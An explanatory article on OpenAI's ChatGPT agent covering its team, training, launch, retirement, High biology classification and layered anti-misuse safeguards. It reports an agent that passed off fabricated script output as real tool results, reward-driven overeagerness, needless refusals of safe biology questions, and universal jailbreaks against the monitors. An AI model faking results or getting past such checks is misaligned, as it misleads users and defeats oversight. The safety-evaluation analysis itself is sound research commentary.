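# The leadership of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent launch in July 2025

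## Who led the launch and how two teams became one

ChatGPT agent was an AI system that OpenAI launched on 17 July 2025 and withdrew about a year later. An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions toward a goal instead of only answering questions. A subscriber picked "agent mode" in a ChatGPT conversation and described a task in ordinary words, such as planning a trip or comparing three competitors in a slide deck. The system then worked through the task on a virtual computer that the user could watch and take over. It could open websites, run code, fill in forms and hand back a finished file.

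With the launch, OpenAI published a system card, its usual document for reporting a model's safety tests and safeguards. It also applied its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm and for the safeguards they require. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the launch post, reports that OpenAI decided as a result to treat the model as High capability in biology and chemistry.

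### Operator, deep research and the merged agent

OpenAI released Operator first, in January 2025. It controlled a remote web browser by looking at the page and then clicking, scrolling and typing. People used it to buy things, book tickets and fill out forms. At first it was available only to subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan, according to *Computer Use Gains Momentum*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Deep research, which followed about two weeks later, searched the web, read many pages and wrote a long report with citations.

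Operator handled long articles poorly and could not write a detailed report. Deep research read quickly because it used a text browser, but that browser could not click through an interactive page, fill in a form or get past a login. One of the most common requests from deep research users was for access to paywalled articles, which Operator could reach.

The merged agent had both browsers and several other tools:

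- The text browser searched and read large amounts of writing fast.
- The visual browser showed the model the page as a person sees it, so that it could click, type, scroll and drag.
- The terminal, a window for typed commands, let the model run code, analyse files and build spreadsheets or slides. Through it the model could also call APIs, the interfaces by which programs talk to each other.
- Connectors linked ChatGPT to outside apps such as Gmail and GitHub. They let the agent look things up. To change anything on those sites, the user still had to log in through the visual browser.

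The agent also included an image generator. All the tools had what the team called shared state, meaning that they worked on the same files and task context, as programs on an ordinary computer do. The model could download a file in a browser, edit it in the terminal and open the result in the visual browser. With two separate products, the user would have had to move files from one to the other.

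### The people

OpenAI signed the launch post in the company's name, so the job titles come from the press. Landymore's article for the technology site Futurism, *OpenAI's New AI Agent Takes One Hour to Order Food*, calls Isa Fulford the project's research lead and Yash Kumar its product lead. The fullest account of which team each person came from is *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, a podcast interview that Fulford and two colleagues, Casey Chu and Edward Sun, gave to the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital.

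Fulford and Sun had both worked on deep research, and Sun talked in the interview about training it. He appears as Zhiqing Sun in the listing for OpenAI's launch video, *Introduction to ChatGPT agent* (2025). Chu came from the research team behind Operator, known inside the company as CUA, for computer-using agent. Kumar ran the applied team, which covered engineering, product and design. Fulford described him in that role but did not say which of the two earlier products he had worked on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened and closed the livestream.

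These people built and presented the product, but a wider group worked on its safety. Fulford listed the safety, governance and legal teams alongside research and engineering. Chu credited a colleague, identified in the transcript only as "Karen", with leading the effort on biological risk.

### Why they merged

Chu and Fulford said the two teams looked over their plans and noticed that each had what the other lacked. Chu called it "a match made in heaven". Some usage data also supported the merger. A team member named Eric had analysed the prompts people typed into Operator and found that many were research tasks, often ending in an action, such as researching a trip and then booking it. OpenAI gave the same reason in its launch post.

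Neither account includes a figure for "many", and Operator's early users were paying $200 a month, so they may not be typical of ChatGPT users. Still, the finding fits the team's intended customer, whom Chu described as a "prosumer", someone at work or at home who will wait half an hour for a detailed result.

Complementary tools are a stronger reason to combine two abilities in one product than in one model, since OpenAI could have kept two specialist models and routed each request to the right one. Sun argued for a single model on the grounds that skills carried over in training. Practice at research helped with operating a computer and making slides, and vice versa, though Sun gave no measurements of this effect. Fulford added that users would find it easiest to have a single assistant that works out what a task needs.

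The launch results are at least consistent with the idea that merging helped, since the agent beat each earlier product at something close to that product's speciality. On BrowseComp, OpenAI's own test of finding obscure facts on the web, OpenAI reported 68.9% for the agent, 17.4 percentage points above deep research. On WebArena, which tests practical tasks on websites, the agent improved on the model behind Operator. It is unclear how much of the gain came from merging, because the tools and the training changed at the same time. The agent was also far below human level on some of its new skills. It scored 45.5% on SpreadsheetBench, a test of editing real-world spreadsheets, against 71.3% for people.

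Fulford said deep research had three or four researchers for most of its life, and Chu put the Operator research side at around six to eight. Together that makes nine to twelve people, not counting new hires or Kumar's engineers. Sun said the groups' roles overlapped, with applied engineers helping to train the model and researchers helping to deploy it. They had worked together for only a few months when the product came out.

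Fulford said the team had framed the training run as a "minimum shippable de-risk", meaning the smallest version worth releasing and a test of whether the combined approach worked at all. She immediately added that this framing was mostly for internal public relations, so it should not be taken as an admission that the team released something half-finished. More seriously, she also said that the release was the most basic version the two teams could make together, and that the same methods had much further to go.

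### How the model learned to pick its tools

Nobody wrote rules for when the agent should use which tool. The team relied on reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries a task, receives a score, and changes so that whatever earned a high score becomes more likely next time. Sun said that it was the same technique OpenAI had used for o1, its earlier reasoning model. As he and his colleagues described it to Sequoia Capital, the process went roughly like this:

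1. The team put all the tools into one virtual machine and gave the model access to everything.
2. It wrote tasks that were hard enough to require those tools. Some asked for an obscure fact somewhere on the internet, some for a long article of the deep research kind, and others covered whatever else the team wanted the model to do well. Each task needed a result that could receive a grade, because without a grade there is nothing to learn from.
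3. The model attempted the tasks on a very large number of machines at once, using the live internet.
4. It earned a reward when it finished a task correctly and efficiently.
5. Over many attempts, the sequences of actions that led to rewards became more frequent.

The reward for efficiency largely explains why the model learns to combine the two browsers. Scrolling through a long article in the visual browser is slow, but a model that uses only the text browser will fail any task that depends on a picture or an interactive calendar. A mixture scores best, so the model gradually moves toward it during training. In Sun's example of a restaurant booking, the trained model first reads about restaurants in the text browser, then switches to the visual one to look at photographs of the food and check for free tables, because websites usually display availability through code that a text browser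 cannot run.

Fulford said the method needed little data because a small set of carefully chosen tasks could teach a new ability. This worked only because the model was already fairly competent, since a model that never completes a task never earns a reward. Chu said his team had spent two or three years getting a model to understand web pages visually. He traced the project back to World of Bits, a 2017 OpenAI research effort that tried to train software to use the web by mouse and keyboard but was too ambitious for its time. He attributed the difference between the two projects to scale, guessing that training had grown by a factor of something like 100,000, though he made clear that he did not know the real figure.

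Sun said the hardest part was keeping the training stable. He described hundreds of thousands of virtual machines running at the same time, while Chu had said "thousands of VMs, maybe", and nobody in the interview settled which was right. Websites went down or hit their capacity limits, and some training runs failed.

Fulford acknowledged a weakness in rewarding the model for finishing a task. Deep research could only read, which limited the damage it could do, but the new agent could complete a task and cause harm along the way. Asked to buy something, it might buy a hundred versions to make sure the user liked one of them. A reward based only on whether the right item arrived would not penalize the other ninety-nine purchases. The team therefore had to add safety training and checks outside the model, including a monitor that watches the agent and stops it when something looks suspicious.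 Chu conceded that the model could still get fooled and was sometimes "a bit too overeager" to finish the job.

### The livestream and the cupcakes

OpenAI presented the agent in a livestream of about 25 minutes, which Altman opened by promising "a banger", according to TechRadar's live coverage, *OpenAI just announced ChatGPT Agent*. The presenters asked the agent to prepare for a wedding, including a gift and hotels. While it worked in the background, they used a phone to have it make stickers of the team's mascot. They also interrupted it mid-task to show that it could take new instructions. In another demonstration, the agent pulled its own test scores from Google Drive and turned them into slides.

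In the demonstration that drew criticism, the agent mapped a tour of every Major League Baseball stadium and put one of the stops in the Gulf of Mexico. Landymore pointed this out, added that the game times also appeared to be wrong, and noted that a plain web search turns up dozens of sites with advice on the same trip. Kumar said on screen, "Cool looking map, I guess." By Landymore's account, the presenters mostly passed over such errors and seemed reluctant to check the agent's work.

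One bad map is weak evidence of how often the agent made mistakes, but better evidence of how easily people miss them. The people who knew the system best let an obvious error, a stop in the sea, through in a launch video. A customer checking a forty-row spreadsheet would find mistakes much harder to spot.

Landymore also complained that the agent was slow. Fulford had told WIRED magazine about using it to order cupcakes, which took almost an hour. "It was easier than me doing it myself," she said, "because I didn't want to do it." That is a fair defence if the goal is to save the user effort, which is how the team thought of the product. Chu described a person setting a task, stepping away and coming back to a result. He mentioned a financial model of OpenAI that took 28 minutes and a task of his own that ran for an hour.

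The defence depends on the user being able to step away. Landymore thought users couldn't, because the agent asked permission before any consequential action and so needed someone nearby. An hour's wait is a small inconvenience if the user only has to tap once at the end, but a large one if the agent stops every few minutes for help with a form. The agent did have trouble with forms. Fulford told Sequoia Capital that the hardest task, for some reason, was choosing a date from a pop-up calendar, which is a problem for a product meant to make bookings.

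### What replaced agent mode

The product's release notes, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), record only the launch to Pro, Plus and Team subscribers in July 2025 and the extension to Enterprise and Edu customers on 8 August. OpenAI later closed the separate Operator website because the agent did the same work.

OpenAI introduced the successor, ChatGPT Work, on 9 July 2026 in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). The agent runs on the GPT-5.6 model and builds on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It works across a user's apps and files, can stay with a project for hours, and produces documents, spreadsheets and slides. This is close to what Fulford's team had set out to do.

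OpenAI said little about the end of the older product, agent mode. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) have no entry for it from late June to mid-September, though they give a shutdown date for Atlas, the company's web browser, and announce the end of several smaller features in that period. By 15 July subscribers were complaining on OpenAI's forum, in a thread titled *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*. One reported that ChatGPT Work was no substitute because it could open LinkedIn but got stuck at the login page.

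By early September, OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* opened by saying that the agent was "no longer available" and directed readers to ChatGPT Work. Further down, the same page still listed the plans on which agent mode was "currently available". Between late June and 3 September 2026, OpenAI added a notice to the launch post calling it outdated. Agent mode most likely ended around the time OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, at least for some subscribers, but OpenAI's notes don't give the exact day.

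On 25 August, OpenAI restored the missing login feature, letting ChatGPT Work continue a task on some websites after the user signs in. The company told Plus and Pro subscribers that they could now hand off a task and step away while the agent worked, and that it would still ask before completing a reservation or payment.

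## Why OpenAI treated the agent as High capability in biology

ChatGPT agent was the first model that OpenAI released under its High safeguards for biology. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI called the decision precautionary. It did not claim that the model had reached the High threshold, and it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

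### What High means

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it can give "novice" actors meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so the definition fits a biology student better than a random member of the public. The help is measured against what a novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, so a model can meet the definition without being any better than the model before it. Helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat falls under a higher threshold, called Critical.

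If OpenAI finds that a model has reached High, it must have safeguards against misuse in place before release and must protect the model against theft. OpenAI takes on the same duties when it treats a model as High without that finding. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company, makes these findings. Its options under the framework include finding that a model has crossed a threshold, finding that it has not, and asking for deeper research. Treating a model as High without a finding is not a listed option. The closest provision is a promise to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding. In July OpenAI went further and launched the agent with the safeguards already running.

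Boaz Barak and Keren Gu of OpenAI blurred the distinction when they explained the decision on social media. Both wrote that OpenAI had "classified" the model as High, and Gu referred to the time "before we reached High capability". Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*, took the classification to mean that the model can aid such development. That is more than OpenAI claimed in the system card, and more than Barak or Gu claimed when they went into detail.

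### Who decided

The SAG recommended treating the launch as High and found the safeguards sufficient. Under the framework, "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes every final decision, if necessary without the SAG. Leadership also appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

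Final approval therefore lay with Sam Altman or someone he chose. In the system card, OpenAI writes only "we" and does not name that person, list the members of the SAG, or say whether anyone disagreed.

Barak and Gu spoke in support of the decision, but they may not have made it. Nolan describes Barak as a member of OpenAI's technical staff, and VentureBeat places Gu on the Safety Research team. Neither describes them as members of the SAG. Gu may be the "Karen" whom Casey Chu credited with leading the work on biological risk, since a transcriber could easily mishear "Keren", but this is a guess.

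### The argument for acting before proof

OpenAI had prepared the ground a month earlier. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, expected some successors of o3 to reach High. (o3 was OpenAI's reasoning model of April 2025, and ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family.) The company made the same prediction in OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). Together with the system card, that post yields an argument that goes like this:

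1. OpenAI's earlier models were already on the cusp of High.
2. ChatGPT agent was slightly more capable than they were.
3. Gains of this size look minor one at a time, but they add up, and enough of them will carry a model over the threshold.
4. Nobody can observe the crossing directly, because the tests rest on assumptions about how someone would make a bioweapon, and those assumptions are hard to check.
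5. The harm would be severe. OpenAI sets the bar at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
6. So the safeguards should be in place before anyone has proof.

The last step is to weigh the expected harm against the burden of safeguards. Let *p* be the probability that the model really is High, *L* the expected harm from releasing such a model without safeguards, and *c* the burden of the safeguards, including the legitimate biology questions that go unanswered. Precaution is worthwhile whenever *pL* > *c*, so if *L* is enormous, a small *p* is enough. OpenAI did not write out this calculation, but its refusal to "wait and see" whether a biological attack happens follows the same reasoning.

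Barak also argued that biology was a particular worry because materials are less of an obstacle for biological threats than for nuclear and radiological weapons. Security therefore depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skills. An unprotected ChatGPT agent could narrow the gap in knowledge by giving advice closer to an expert's. Barak thought the claim that models only repeat what a search engine would find might have been true in 2024 but was "definitely not true today". He could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice, but he thought releasing it without strong protections would have been "deeply irresponsible".

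Barak named two scarce things, knowledge and laboratory skills, but claimed only that the agent could supply the knowledge. A person who has read an excellent explanation of a technique still has to carry it out. OpenAI's June post was also more guarded than Barak about materials, describing access to labs and sensitive materials as a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one. The central question in the dispute is how much protection the missing skills provide, and OpenAI had no laboratory result to answer it at launch.

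Gu's thread is preserved mostly in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT Agent Is Standing By* (2025), a long commentary on the launch. Gu repeated the admission about definitive evidence but defined High more loosely than the framework does, as a model that could significantly lower the barriers to misuse "even if risk isn't certain". The agent clearly qualifies under that definition. Gu also called the launch a pivotal moment because the safeguards had gone from a plan to an operational requirement. This seems right, since OpenAI had previously relied on its models being too weak to pose severe risks in biology and was now relying on the safeguards.

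### What the tests found

OpenAI and its outside testers mostly tested a helpful-only model, a version trained without refusals, so that the results would reflect what the model could do. Three of the tests have human scores for comparison.

| Test | Content | ChatGPT agent | Human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 questions on repairing a faulty published lab protocol | Highest of the models, but below the median expert | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% |
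| Virology troubleshooting | 350 questions, some relying on images, on experiments that went wrong | No higher than earlier models | Average 40% |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on things people usually learn only by working in the field | Above strong individual experts, no higher than the consensus | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% |

The agent outscored its predecessors only on ProtocolQA, where it still scored below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. OpenAI had earlier published a score of 43% for o3 on this test, just above that median, but lowered it after further work to remove contamination, which occurs when a model finds the answers online instead of working them out.

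The agent beat the average human on the virology test, but so did every other model in the comparison, including GPT-4o, a much older system that OpenAI never treated as High. Beating the human average on this test therefore doesn't show that a model has reached the High threshold.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the agent more closely. Eight of its staff found it roughly as capable as o3 on tasks that did not depend on finding and combining many sources. On 25 virology questions, the agent answered those that o3 could answer and failed those that o3 usually failed. It scored below o3 on two other sets of ten questions, but those results mean little because the product appeared to change during testing and began answering after about 15 seconds of thought.

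The agent did better on questions where searching helped. SecureBio picked ten questions from its hardest test, World-Class Biology, that depended on a thorough search of the scientific literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, a newsletter published the day after the launch, singled out this result as a sign of greater risk.

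The result is real but weak evidence. A system with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, which was o3's average, would still get four or more out of ten about one time in twenty. In August, SecureBio measured o3 at about 44% on World-Class Biology, so the ten questions came from the part of the test where o3 was weakest. The agent could do something o3 struggled with, but these questions are a poor measure of the average difference between the two.

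In SecureBio's qualitative testing, two virologists spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from the agent. They found that it cited obscure publications more accurately than earlier models and could handle a request with many parts in one go. On one hazardous planning task, the agent got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models, but it only partly succeeded. On another, it failed to run a piece of biological design software, wrote substitute scripts, and passed off their output as the real tool's results, which would have wasted a lot of time for an attacker who believed it.

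OpenAI also gave seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity three to five hours each with the helpful-only model. They rated its success at an average of about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. It answered questions at close to the level of a subject matter expert but did worse when it had to act, for instance by operating design tools. The experts thought that graduate students and researchers moving in from other fields would gain the most, because they already had laboratory experience and judgment. An undergraduate with some biology would still lack practical skills, and the model's mistakes could make even a semi-experienced person waste months of work and thousands of dollars. The experts were most concerned about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

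This fits the High threshold awkwardly because the people who gain most are somewhat more skilled than the framework's novice. OpenAI partly addressed this mismatch by also building safeguards against helping experts with known threats, a danger the formal High threshold does not include. Seven experts' impressions after an afternoon with a product are useful evidence about where to look, but they cannot measure how much anyone's chance of success would rise.

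### The o3 problem

OpenAI wrote on 18 June that o3 remained below the High threshold, but a month later it treated the agent, a similar model, as High. If the two were roughly equal on most tests, either o3 also deserved the label or the agent did not.

OpenAI's reply to the claim that the agent did not deserve the High label is that small increases in risk from one model to the next can add up. A company that compares each new model only with its predecessor could pass the threshold without noticing, because every comparison would look reassuring. This is a good answer, and the definition of High supports it, since the baseline is the tools of 2021, not o3.

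It is a poor answer to the claim about o3. If earlier models were close to the threshold and nobody could tell exactly where it was, o3 might already have crossed it. In the inequality above, *p* was only a little smaller for o3 than for the agent, and *L* was just as large. OpenAI's system card gives human scores for several tests but no score at which a model would count as High, so an outsider cannot check whether o3 reached the threshold. OpenAI's decision is partly defensible because it had already rolled out early versions of its safeguards on o3, and the agent's ability to search and combine sources made its launch a sensible point at which to become more careful.

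The results support only the claim that OpenAI could not rule out High capability. That was enough to justify the safeguards, and it would probably have justified them for o3 as well.

### Outside reactions

Mowshowitz was enthusiastic about the decision, arguing that developers should adopt safeguards when they might be needed, without waiting for proof. Nikki Teran, a consultant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, agreed. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, she praised OpenAI for adopting the High classification without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers. Her approval was conditional, and she wanted to know how well the protections would resist deliberate attempts to get around them and how quickly OpenAI could detect and stop anyone trying.

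Transformer also gave OpenAI credit but noted that the public was relying on the goodwill of AI companies. The week before, Elon Musk's xAI had released Grok 4 without any safety information, and testers had since obtained detailed instructions for nerve agents from it. This limits what OpenAI's precaution could achieve, because an attacker turned away by ChatGPT agent could try a competitor. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High model without comparable ones, but only if doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk and OpenAI's own protections stay stronger than the rival's. OpenAI did not use that option for ChatGPT agent.

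### GPT-5 and the laboratory trial

Three weeks after the launch, OpenAI also decided to treat gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 system, as High capability in biology. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses nearly the same wording, but it describes the new model as still "on the cusp" of High and gives the main reason as organisational readiness for later updates that might be more capable. OpenAI did not cite a gain in capability, and there was little gain. SecureBio again found the model similar to o3, and ChatGPT agent kept the top score on ProtocolQA.

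The precedent helps OpenAI's case because the company kept the precaution when it released its flagship product. But it also makes the label less informative. By August, treating a model as High meant that OpenAI wanted the safeguards running on its leading reasoning models, not that a particular model had done something new.

Better evidence about novices came in February 2026, when Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reported a randomised trial. In the trial, 153 novices attempted real laboratory tasks that together modelled the core steps of producing a virus, some with AI models and some with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

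Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, one or two different outcomes could reverse the result. A standard 95% interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by four-fifths or nearly tripling it. Hong and colleagues also pooled the individual tasks, which gave them more successes, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but no benefit is well within that interval.

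The trial is evidence against the more dramatic fears. More than nine in ten novices failed with or without AI help, which suggests that practical skill was a bigger barrier in mid-2025 than Barak's emphasis on knowledge implied. But the trial does not show that the uplift was zero. It also did not test ChatGPT agent separately from other models of the time, and its volunteers are a poor stand-in for the persistent, resourceful novice whom OpenAI's seven experts were worried about.

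## The safeguards against biological misuse and the claim that they suffice

Because it treated ChatGPT agent as High, OpenAI had to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but its framework did not quantify "sufficiently". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic complained that the High standard was "super vague" and did not make clear what level of assurance would suffice. Johannes Heidecke came closest to naming a figure a month before the launch. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), he said that neither 99% nor even "one in 100,000 performance" would be enough for systems that detect harmful use. He wanted "near perfection", with human monitors acting quickly on whatever the automated systems missed.

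The Safety Advisory Group judged the safeguards from an internal report, which OpenAI summarised in the system card without the details that might help an attacker. The argument depends heavily on the kind of attacker OpenAI expected. Working with outside biosecurity experts, the company mapped how someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus and where an AI model would help most. It concluded that such a person would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, which would mean getting past the safeguards repeatedly and risking detection each time. A universal jailbreak, a reusable prompting method that defeats the safeguards across many requests, would make this much easier, so OpenAI concentrated on preventing those.

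### The layers

OpenAI sorted biological content into three categories, which Teran described as a traffic light. Red covers help with weaponization that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. Yellow is practical help with designing, growing or spreading a self-replicating biological agent, which could serve a vaccine project as well as a weapon. Green is general scientific explanation. OpenAI built the following protections around these categories:

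1. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all weaponization requests and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful applications.
2. A fast classifier checks whether content concerns biology at all and, if so, passes it on.
3. A slower reasoning model, the monitor, works out which category a response belongs to and whether the user may see it. The classifier and monitor cover all of the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, calls to outside tools and the final answer.
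4. Automated systems and human reviewers, among them experts on biological threats, look for accounts to ban. They also try to spot banned users who return under another account. In extreme cases OpenAI may notify the police.
5. A rapid repair team handles newly discovered weaknesses. It checks that a reported jailbreak works, patches the automated systems, and decides whether the model needs retraining.
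6. A bug bounty pays outside researchers to find universal jailbreaks.
7. A trusted access programme, still only planned at launch, would give vetted researchers a less restricted version.

In *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI offered a top prize of $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got answers to all ten test questions from a fresh chat. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. Testing began on 29 July, twelve days after the launch, so the bounty could reveal weaknesses in the released product but could not inform the decision to release it. OpenAI chose the participants and bound them to secrecy, so they cannot tell the public how hard the challenge was.

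OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* kept the idea and added the condition that the winning prompt must not trigger moderation, which is closer to what a real attacker would need. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

### What the test figures mean

OpenAI published results for the first three layers. In the table, recall is the share of relevant items that a filter catches, and precision is the share of caught items that are relevant.

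| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Prompts from expert red teamers with biosafety-relevant PhDs | 87.9% safe responses |
| Refusal training | Risky prompts resembling real use | 96.9% safe responses |
| Topic classifier | A sample resembling ordinary traffic | Recall 96.0%, precision 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Hard cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed | Recall 83.8%, precision 64.7% |

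The training had improved since o4-mini, a model OpenAI did not treat as High, which gave safe responses to only 77.9% of the red teamers' prompts. About one in eight of these hard prompts still got past the agent's training, and the other safeguards have to stop those.

Suppose the layers failed independently of one another, and take 1,000 prompts of the kind the red teamers wrote. The model gives an unsafe response to 121. The classifier recognises about 116 of these as biology and sends them on, and the monitor stops about 97. That leaves 24 unsafe answers reaching the user, or 2.4%:

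0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024

Nobody measured that 2.4%, and the figures for the monitor and the classifier come from sets of prompts that differ in difficulty. The monitor was tested on cases chosen partly because an earlier version had failed on them, so its recall on ordinary dangerous requests may well be higher. The classifier's test was easier, since its prompts came mostly from people who were not trying to hide their subject.

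The failures are also unlikely to be independent, because a question disguised well enough to get past the model is more likely than average to get past the classifier and monitor too. Even if every published rate held on the same 1,000 prompts, anywhere from none to all of the 121 that the model missed could get through, depending on how many of them the filters caught.

The example shows why OpenAI needed the bans. With a 2.4% chance of an unsafe answer per prompt, an attacker sending independent prompts would have even odds of getting at least one after about 30 prompts. That falls far short of Heidecke's standard. But one unsafe answer is not nearly enough to build a weapon, and OpenAI would have many chances to notice the account from the other 29 prompts. The claim that the safeguards suffice therefore depends more on catching the person before they collect enough unsafe answers than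 on blocking any particular one.

OpenAI tested this enforcement by running two days of red-team traffic through its review process. The process put every active red teamer in the queue for high-risk cases, and staff banned their accounts. This is encouraging, but people paid to attack a system all day are easier to notice than someone who spreads a few questions over several months and several accounts. OpenAI did not estimate how long it would take to catch such a person.

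### The cost to legitimate biology

OpenAI accepted more wrongly blocked answers in exchange for fewer missed dangerous ones. The monitor's false alarms are more serious than the classifier's because they can block an answer, while a classifier that mistakes a cookery question for biology only sends it to the monitor. On the hard test, about 35 of every 100 items the monitor flagged were acceptable.

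That share could be higher or lower in ordinary use. Easy questions should cause fewer mistakes than borderline ones, but dangerous requests are rare, so even a small error rate on harmless questions could produce more false alarms than real catches. Without the error rate on ordinary traffic, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect is larger. Red teamers also reported 25 cases in which the model seemed needlessly cautious in safe biological conversations.

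Researchers can lose out even when every layer works perfectly, because experts as well as novices need help with troubleshooting. OpenAI's yellow category includes work on vaccines, drugs and therapies, and the public version withholds detailed help with all of it. OpenAI said in its June post that this was deliberate, and that the model would offer high-level insights useful to experts but leave out the detail and laboratory troubleshooting that a novice would need.

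OpenAI's answer was trusted access, which would give approved users in fields such as biodefence detailed replies to dual-use questions while still blocking weaponization. OpenAI planned to assess each applicant's biosafety, security and intended use. It acknowledged that this would move part of the risk to the programme's members, because a careless laboratory could expose the less restricted model to others. Teran asked how the vetting would work, and at launch there was no programme to examine. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* later presented GPT-Rosalind and Rosalind Biodefense as the first implementation of a wider strategy that included trusted access.

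### The novice quiz study

OpenAI tested the safeguards on novices most directly with a pair of quizzes. It first tried the method on experienced red teamers without a background in biosafety. It then had a vendor recruit contractors trained in science or engineering, but not biology. Everyone spent at least a day getting used to the agent.

Each participant took two 60-minute quizzes, one with search engines and other ordinary resources but no language model, and one with ChatGPT agent available. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions about producing either anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin. Graders gave partial credit for specific and complete answers.

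| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

The agent group scored 5.8 points higher on abrin and 0.9 points lower on anthrax. OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect, which is fair but narrower than it may sound.

OpenAI had designed the study to detect an effect of *d* = 0.6. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and on the abrin quiz 0.6 is roughly 14 percentage points. The company then tested whether the true effect was larger than 0.6 and found no sign that it was (*p* = 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax). Values this high make a very large benefit unlikely, but they don't show that the benefit was zero or even small. The published scores imply a *d* of about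 0.26 for abrin, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 points worse with the agent to 15 points better.

Participants also used a version of the product with its safeguards on. That was the right choice for testing the safeguards, but the scores don't measure how much the underlying model could help a novice. If the agent made little difference, the refusals might have worked, or the model might not have been much better than a search engine for these questions.

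OpenAI concluded more from the study than it supports. It cited the quizzes as evidence against the risk that users might gather dangerous information bit by bit across several sessions, saying that the novices had been unable to gain significant uplift. But each novice had an hour, while the threat model involves someone who keeps trying for weeks or months.

### Attempts to break the safeguards

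Casey Chu told Sequoia Capital that the team had done "many weeks of red teaming" to make sure nobody could use the model to create bioweapons. He credited "Karen", probably Keren Gu, with leading the work.

The results fell short of the absolute goal Chu had described. Sixteen red teamers with relevant PhDs made 179 submissions to OpenAI, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI said that before launch it had either fixed the problem in each case or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

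Over four rounds of testing and repair, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI said it had patched all seven, but when it published the system card, it had not yet sent the updated system back to UK AISI for further testing. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the patches worked.

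Two months later, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gave a fuller account of the testing. UK AISI tested from May through the release of GPT-5 in August and produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Its testers had information about the safeguards that an ordinary attacker would lack, and OpenAI had turned off account bans for them. Seven successes under those conditions do not mean that a criminal would have had any.

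According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end of the process, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finding one. This is the best evidence for OpenAI's argument because it concerns detection over many attempts, which the argument depends on. But it was made public by OpenAI, the company being tested, and it describes the end of a process that continued after the July launch.

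FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing the agent. It found three vulnerabilities that each got past some but not all layers of the safeguards, and concluded that the agent seemed more resilient to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested similarly. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools, which could become a single point of failure if someone compromised it. FAR.AI still preferred this approach to checking only the final answer, since a monitor that sees the reasoning can take the model's intent into account.

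The warning also applies to the bans, because OpenAI used the same categories of dangerous content to train the model, guide the monitor and select accounts for review. If the categories omit something, several layers could fail to catch it, and there would then be less protection than the number of layers suggests.

### Whether the safeguards suffice

Like OpenAI, other AI companies moved from relying on their models being too weak to be dangerous to relying on safeguards. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, noted that by late August three competitors had also said their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities.

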